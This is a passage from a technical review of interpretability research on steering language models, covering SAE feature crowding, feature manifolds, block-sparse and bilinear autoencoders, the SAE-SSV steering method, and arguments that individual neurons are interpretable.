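Khan and colleagues tested whether the neighbours of easily steered features also point towards refusal. They averaged the decoder directions of the selected features to get a rough refusal direction, then measured how closely each feature's 50 neighbours aligned with it. The average similarity was 0.129 for features that were easy to steer and 0.038 for those that were hard to steer. This fits the explanation, but the measurement is partly circular. If many of the selected features lie in one crowded region, their average points towards that region, and features there will have well-aligned neighbours by construction.

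It is also unclear whether neighbouring features cause the effect on refusal. Suppose the later layers compute refusal from the activation's projection onto a single direction r. Adding a decoder direction d with coefficient α then raises refusal in proportion to α times the cosine similarity of d and r. Deleting every other direction from the SAE would not change this effect. The density of neighbouring features could still predict it, because a dictionary with many features related to refusal will have many directions near r. If this account is right, a feature's similarity to r, with r measured independently of the SAE, should predict the effect better than density does, and density should be a poor predictor for behaviours that few features represent.

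Whether a crowded or an isolated feature shifts its neighbours' readouts less depends on the coefficients used to compare them. In the 9B Gemma model, neighbour density is about 0.26 for a crowded feature, one standard deviation above the average, and about 0.17 for an isolated one, one standard deviation below. Suppose the crowded feature needs a coefficient of 3 to steer the output and the isolated one needs 5. With a coefficient of 3 for both, the crowded feature shifts its neighbours' readouts by 0.78 on average and the isolated one by 0.51. With the coefficient each one needs, the shifts are 0.78 and 0.85, so the crowded feature shifts them slightly less.

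Duan compares raw counts of side effects across features at the same coefficient. Dividing each count by the size of the feature's effect only partly corrects for differences in strength, because that effect includes every change in the logits, wanted or not. Khan and colleagues plan to use tests of reasoning and truthfulness to measure side effects, both at the coefficient each feature needs to change the behaviour and at a shared coefficient of 1. Until someone runs these tests, it is unknown whether crowded features are better or worse for producing the same change in behaviour.

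### Crowding is not evidence of a manifold

Crowding among features can have several causes, so these results are not specific evidence for the manifold account, in which many features tile one curve. Tiling does produce crowding, as in the toy circles of Michaud and colleagues, but so does feature splitting, which Liu and colleagues use to explain their gains from adding neighbouring features. Features for related things also crowd together when they share a component, as in the example of cats, dogs and pets. Widening the dictionary is enough to raise density as well. In the smaller Gemma model, average density rose from 0.19 to 0.32 when the dictionary was four times as wide.

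Density is also a poor detector of tiling. If twelve features are spaced evenly around a flat circle, each has two neighbours on the circle with a cosine similarity of 0.87 and two with 0.5, while the other seven are perpendicular to it or point away. Only four of its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary would therefore come from the circle. If the rest have a typical similarity of 0.2, the circle raises the feature's density by about 0.04, a little less than one standard deviation among the features in the 9B model. Similarity to the nearest neighbour would be a better detector, since 0.87 is far above the average of 0.40. Neither measure would detect a curve that an SAE captures with two perpendicular features.

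Joint activity should be more informative, because Bhalla and colleagues found that it separates manifolds where decoder similarity fails. Khan and colleagues found no reliable link between joint activity and cost, but they estimated joint activity from only 99 prompts. In the 9B model at layer 20, 59 of the 75 features were never active on those prompts, which seems inconsistent with choosing the features for their activity on the same pool. It is still unknown whether features that are active together also steer alike.

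### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare features that lie on a known manifold with features that don't but are otherwise alike. Bhalla and colleagues have already identified manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B for nine concepts, including temperature, years and weekdays, along with the SAE features that cover them. An experimenter could pair each of these features with one from the same SAE that isn't on a known manifold but has about the same neighbour density, nearest-neighbour similarity, activation frequency and output score. The experimenter would then set the coefficients so that both features change their own target tokens by the same amount, and measure stability, collateral spread and the quality of longer texts.

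The manifold account predicts two patterns that crowding alone does not. First, if a feature covers one stretch of a curve, its effect should depend on where the activation starts. Steering with a cold-weather feature should move a text about mild weather smoothly towards the cold end. If the text is about extreme heat, the same straight push may lead off the manifold, and the output should be less predictable. Second, unintended effects should fall mainly on features of the same manifold. The matched partners should show neither pattern. Bhalla and colleagues hold that only the whole group carries the geometry, so the test should also steer groups, with equally large groups of partners as controls.

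The main obstacle is the small number of known manifolds. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups takes about 64 independent features in each group. Nine concepts with ten features each would supply 90 features, but features on the same manifold are not independent, so the effective sample size would be closer to nine. A convincing result would require many more known manifolds or a much larger difference.

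Nobody appears to have run this comparison. The experiments on curved paths steered along known manifolds, but most didn't use SAE features. Engels and colleagues steered weekdays with a plane from a cluster of SAE features, but they compared it with a plane fitted to the activations rather than with one from an unrelated cluster. Levinson came closest, by steering with both the simplex-shaped clusters and the random ones. A direction from the fitted shape pushed the activation towards one corner, and a language model judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description.

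On this test, the eight real clusters that qualified averaged 0.28, and the three random clusters that qualified averaged 0.26. But both groups had met the same geometric criteria, so the experiment did not compare clusters that have a simplex shape with clusters that lack one. It is also a weak test of the manifold account because the shapes are flat, nobody knows independently what the clusters represent, and Levinson did not match the random clusters for crowding or measure what else the steering changed.

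## Methods built for groups of features, and the case for neurons

Grouping SAE features after training works only as well as the method that finds the groups. Several teams have instead changed the dictionary so that one unit can cover a whole curve. Others keep an ordinary SAE and steer with many of its features at once. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire questioned the need for learned dictionaries, arguing that a model's neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed.

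### Blocks in place of single directions

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries they call block-sparse featurizers. A block is a small group of decoder directions, usually three, that switch on and off together. The decoder works as in an ordinary SAE, but the encoder selects blocks instead of single features. It computes one number for each direction, treats each block's numbers as a vector, and keeps the k blocks with the longest vectors, setting the others to zero. The numbers inside a block may be negative.

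For example, a block with two perpendicular directions can span the plane of a circle of radius one centred on the origin. The point at 40 degrees then has the coordinates 0.77 and 0.64, and the point at 200 degrees has −0.94 and −0.34. Both vectors have length 1, so the length indicates that the concept is present and the coordinates give the position on the circle. An ordinary SAE needs at least three features to represent the same circle.

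Fel and colleagues tested three versions, one of which, the group lasso, applies its sparsity penalty to the length of each block's vector. A ReLU SAE can lower its penalty by tiling a circle with extra directions, but this would not help the group lasso, because the block's length is already 1 everywhere on the circle. Most of the experiments use another version, the Grassmannian, which keeps the directions within a block perpendicular and also uses them as the encoder's weights.

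On artificial sums of known shapes, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, depending on the version, while the best-matching feature of a TopK SAE explained about 53%. Some of this gap comes from the test itself, because a single direction cannot reproduce a circle. Grouping the SAE's features first would make the comparison fairer, and doing so raised the score considerably in a similar test by Jerpelea and Ananthram. The artificial data also exactly match the assumptions behind the block design.

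SMixAE and MFA, two earlier methods with multi-dimensional units from research on language models, scored 71% and 38% on the same data. MFA rebuilds an activation as a weighted average of points from several subspaces, so it cannot represent their sum, much like the landmark dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues analysed. Adding the contributions instead of averaging them raised MFA's score to 88%, although Fel and colleagues regard this change as a heuristic. Allowing negative values in SMixAE and selecting whole blocks raised its score to 85%.

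### Tests of blocks on vision models

The true shapes in real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each dictionary needs to describe an activation at a fixed level of error. Many of those bits are used to list which units are active. With 1,000 blocks of three directions and ten active blocks, the list takes about 78 bits. An SAE that activates any 30 of the same 3,000 directions needs about 239. The total also includes bits for the activation values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. For the vision model DINOv3, the total was lowest with two to four directions per block. Even when blocks had room for 16 directions, they used only about three on average.

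In InceptionV1, an older vision model known for neurons that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, a single block responded to curves at every orientation. As a test curve rotated through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop made mostly of three waves, with one, two and three cycles per turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The loop resembles the rippled circle of months in language models. In DINOv3, one block tracked the brightness of a scene and another tracked the amount of shadow, across twelve rendered objects under a moving sun.

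Fel and colleagues used blocks for steering only in SDXL, a model that generates images. An activation can stay inside a block's subspace and still leave the manifold. For example, the straight line from Monday to Thursday stays in the plane of the weekday circle but leaves the circle itself. The researchers therefore fitted a grid of points to the activations that occur within a block, and set the block to each point in turn. The pictures of hats, men and cups of coffee varied fairly smoothly across the grid, although its axes had no clear meaning. The researchers showed only example images, and did not measure success or side effects or compare the method with steering by single SAE features.

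These experiments do not include a language model. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying blocks directly to language would be a mistake, because they expect some representations to be hierarchical, change over time or overlap. A set of separate subspaces would describe these representations badly.

### Units that respond to products

Bilinear autoencoders change what the dictionary reconstructs, and researchers have applied them to language models from the start. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace the activation x with the table of all products of two of its entries. For an activation of 1,024 numbers, the table has about a million entries. Each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the activation:

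z = (l · x)(r · x)

The decoder reuses the encoder's weights to rebuild the table, and an algebraic shortcut gives the error without ever writing the table out.

Products make it possible for one unit to describe a curved shape. If u and v are perpendicular directions of length one in the plane of a circle with radius r, every point on the circle satisfies

(u · x)² + (v · x)² = r²

A unit that computes the left-hand side therefore has the same value everywhere on the circle and is zero at the centre. Adding two linear features gives only (u + v) · x, the readout of another single direction. The quadratic unit identifies the plane, and projecting the activation onto that plane gives the position on the circle. However, x and −x have the same products, so the reconstruction cannot distinguish them.

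The sparsity penalty also differs from that of an SAE. For a list z of one unit's activations over n tokens, it is

(‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖z‖₂ is the length of the list. The result is 0 if the unit is active on only one token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. Halving every activation changes nothing, so the penalty does not push the values towards zero as the usual one does.

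Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3 0.6B and looked for groups of units that interact strongly. Roughly half of the about 50 groups they inspected showed some nonlinear structure, including a circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different uses of "new". The search favoured groups likely to contain curves, so this proportion is not an estimate of how common curves are.

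A later version, described in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), lets each unit combine several squared projections, so the grouping happens during training. On Qwen 3.5 0.8B, these composite units reconstructed activations better than units with one squared projection each, but worse than units with no limit on how many they combine. This order is expected, since each freer design can reproduce the stricter ones. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite units well. Units without the limit spread over many dimensions, so the composite units' compactness comes largely from the training constraint and may not reflect the activations.

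Quadratic units are still unstable. Individual units agreed by only 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in sparsity penalty strength. The overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues had found the same pattern for the unstable features of ordinary SAEs.

Neither study steered a model with these units. Dooms and colleagues suggest that the weights could help keep a steered activation on the manifold. This seems plausible in the circle example, because the unit's value would fall from r² towards zero as the activation moved towards the centre. But someone would still have to test whether correcting that fall improves the model's output.

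### A steering vector made from many SAE features

More evidence on text exists for methods that combine the features of an ordinary SAE. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, learn a steering vector that may use only a chosen set of features. The method needs labelled examples of two classes, such as positive and negative reviews:

1. Rank the features by how much their average activation differs between the classes, relative to the variation within each class, and keep 128.
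2. Train 50 linear classifiers on samples of the data, average their weights, and keep the few features that separate the classes best.
3. Start with the difference between the two classes' average activations on these features.
4. Adjust the vector by training. The loss rewards moving examples towards the target class and away from the other one, and penalises poor text and large weights.

To steer, SAE-SSV adds the vector to the SAE's feature activations and decodes the result. Because the decoder is linear, this shifts every reconstructed activation by the same amount. The method therefore steers in a straight line, along a sum of several decoder directions, and uses no curved structure.

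GPT-4o-mini judged whether the steered text had the intended property. The table compares SAE-SSV with the best of four methods that steer without an SAE. One of the four is CAA, a form of difference-in-means.

| Model | Positive sentiment, SAE-SSV and best other | Right-leaning politics, SAE-SSV and best other | False statements, SAE-SSV and best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% and 45.6% | 60.5% and 45.2% | 34.1% and 31.2% |
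| Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% and 41.2% | 61.3% and 45.4% | 31.7% and 24.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.5% and 42.3% | 55.0% and 39.3% | 27.2% and 21.4% |

SAE-SSV also preserved lexical diversity better than CAA. In Llama, the diversity score changed by +0.09 for sentiment, +0.11 for politics and −0.31 for false statements, compared with −0.35, −0.27 and −0.72 for CAA. The score normally measures the average length of a varied stretch of text. All these changes are negligible if they are in words, but CAA's losses are severe if they are fractions of the normal value.

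None of the four baselines amplifies a single SAE feature, so the comparison does not show how much is gained by using several. A test on Llama with parts of the method removed suggests that the group of features contributes little by itself. Without steering, 12.3% of texts were positive. Steering with the difference between the class averages on the selected features, with no further training, raised this only to 13.7%, and training raised it to 63.2%. He and colleagues did not train a vector the same way without an SAE, a comparison that would show whether the features matter. ReFT-r1, which needs no SAE, steered far better than single SAE features in AxBench.

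The learned vector also relies on features with no obvious link to sentiment. In Llama, its most heavily weighted feature is for negative views of film characters, which fits its training data of film reviews, but the top ten also include features for punctuation and legal injunctions.

Text quality was worse on new data. When He and colleagues applied the Llama sentiment vector to reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, success rose from 20.2% to 37.8%, but the share of incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant texts also rose, from 16.7% to 28.7%. When they applied the vector for false statements to TruthfulQA, success rose from 32.4% to 48.9%, and the share of such texts rose from 9.8% to 41.3%.

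### Moving towards a class average step by step

A steering method can also change many features at once, by amounts that differ for each text. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, train SAEs on the queries of attention heads, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a head reads from. For each kind of output, they average the feature activations into a prototype. They then adjust the activations for a given text in small steps that make the target prototype more probable than the others. A prototype's probability falls as its squared distance from the activations grows.

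The derivative of this objective gives the direction of each step:

target prototype − (p₁ × prototype 1 + p₂ × prototype 2 + …)

where the p's are the current probabilities. With two kinds of output, the bracket always lies on the line between the two prototypes, so every step points the same way and only the distance travelled depends on the text. With three, the path can turn, but only within the flat plane through the prototypes. Like SAE-SSV, the method does not follow a fitted curve, as the spline-based experiments do.

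In one test, a model must find a path through a grid with walls, and a program can check the answer exactly. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen produced a successful short path in 29.3% of cases and a successful safe path in only 3.7%. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas report that their method matched or exceeded prompting and several other steering methods on this and two other tasks. At a comparable success rate, steering the queries changed the next-token probabilities much less than steering the residual stream did. This advantage comes at least partly from where they steer, since a query affects only which tokens an attention head attends to.

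### Training a model towards a chosen shape

Researchers can also test whether geometry is useful by training a model's activations to take a particular shape. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) does this for the character count that a model needs to predict line breaks. Before fine-tuning, an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the relevant activations at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on the line-break task raised this to 73%, and training the activations directly towards the helix raised it to 93%.

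The last figure mostly shows the training reached its target. The small change from ordinary fine-tuning is more informative because it suggests a model can learn the task without moving much closer to an ideal helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* concludes that a helix may be a reasonable target for improving both the representation and the prediction of line breaks.

A helix may also be the wrong target for other tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their number helix had a causal effect in all five additional tasks they tried. But in integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving simple equations, it explained the model's behaviour less well than principal components did. Number representations therefore probably contain structure that the helix leaves out, and training towards a pure helix could remove that structure.

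Even a large gain in accuracy from such training would be weak evidence about SAE features, because the experimenter chooses the shape, labels the count at every token and changes the model's weights, all without an SAE. A gain would show that a model can compute with a helix. An SAE trained on that model could still split the helix across dozens of features, and an ordinary model might respond no better to steering along its own curves.

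### The case for individual neurons

All these methods learn new units from the activations. Two works from Goodfire argue for studying the model's neurons instead. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, which processes every token separately. Each neuron in the MLP computes a number, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a vector to the residual stream in proportion to the result. Because the function is applied to each neuron separately, a neuron is a natural unit of study, unlike a coordinate of the residual stream.

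Early studies found few interpretable neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that a project he started at OpenAI classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable in 2023, by its most generous measure. But his preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, which count the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately, found that about 90% of these ends had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

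Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that seem to have several functions. Cammarata instead proposes that a neuron expands during training to detect patterns close to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated ones.

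Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6 35B-A3B. In each run of the model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its expert layers, and the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions in three tests:

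- It predicted whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass, since even a vague description can distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text. The second provides much stronger evidence because it measures how well the description replaces the neuron's contribution to the model. Both tests mainly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

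These results weaken the argument that superposition must exist because neurons look like arbitrary mixtures. They do not rule out superposition in the residual stream, where most of the SAEs used for steering operate. A model with 60 layers of 20,000 neurons has 1.2 million in total. Each adds its own fixed direction to a residual stream that may have only 5,000 dimensions, so the directions must overlap even if every neuron has one clear function.

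Neurons that are easy to describe individually can also form a manifold together. Each curve detector in InceptionV1 is easy to describe, yet Fel and colleagues found that together the detectors cover a single loop of orientations. Similarly, a neuron that responds to line lengths of about 40 characters would be judged to have a single function, whether or not it was one of ten that together cover a curve representing character counts. Finding such a manifold requires comparing the response curves of many neurons, and scoring each neuron's description is no substitute for that comparison.

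Good descriptions of neurons don't show that neurons are useful for steering either. In their tests, Tigges and colleagues predict a neuron's activity, reproduce it or find text that causes it, but they never amplify a neuron to change what the model writes. In AxBench, SAE features that were better detectors were no better for steering, and the same could be true of neurons.
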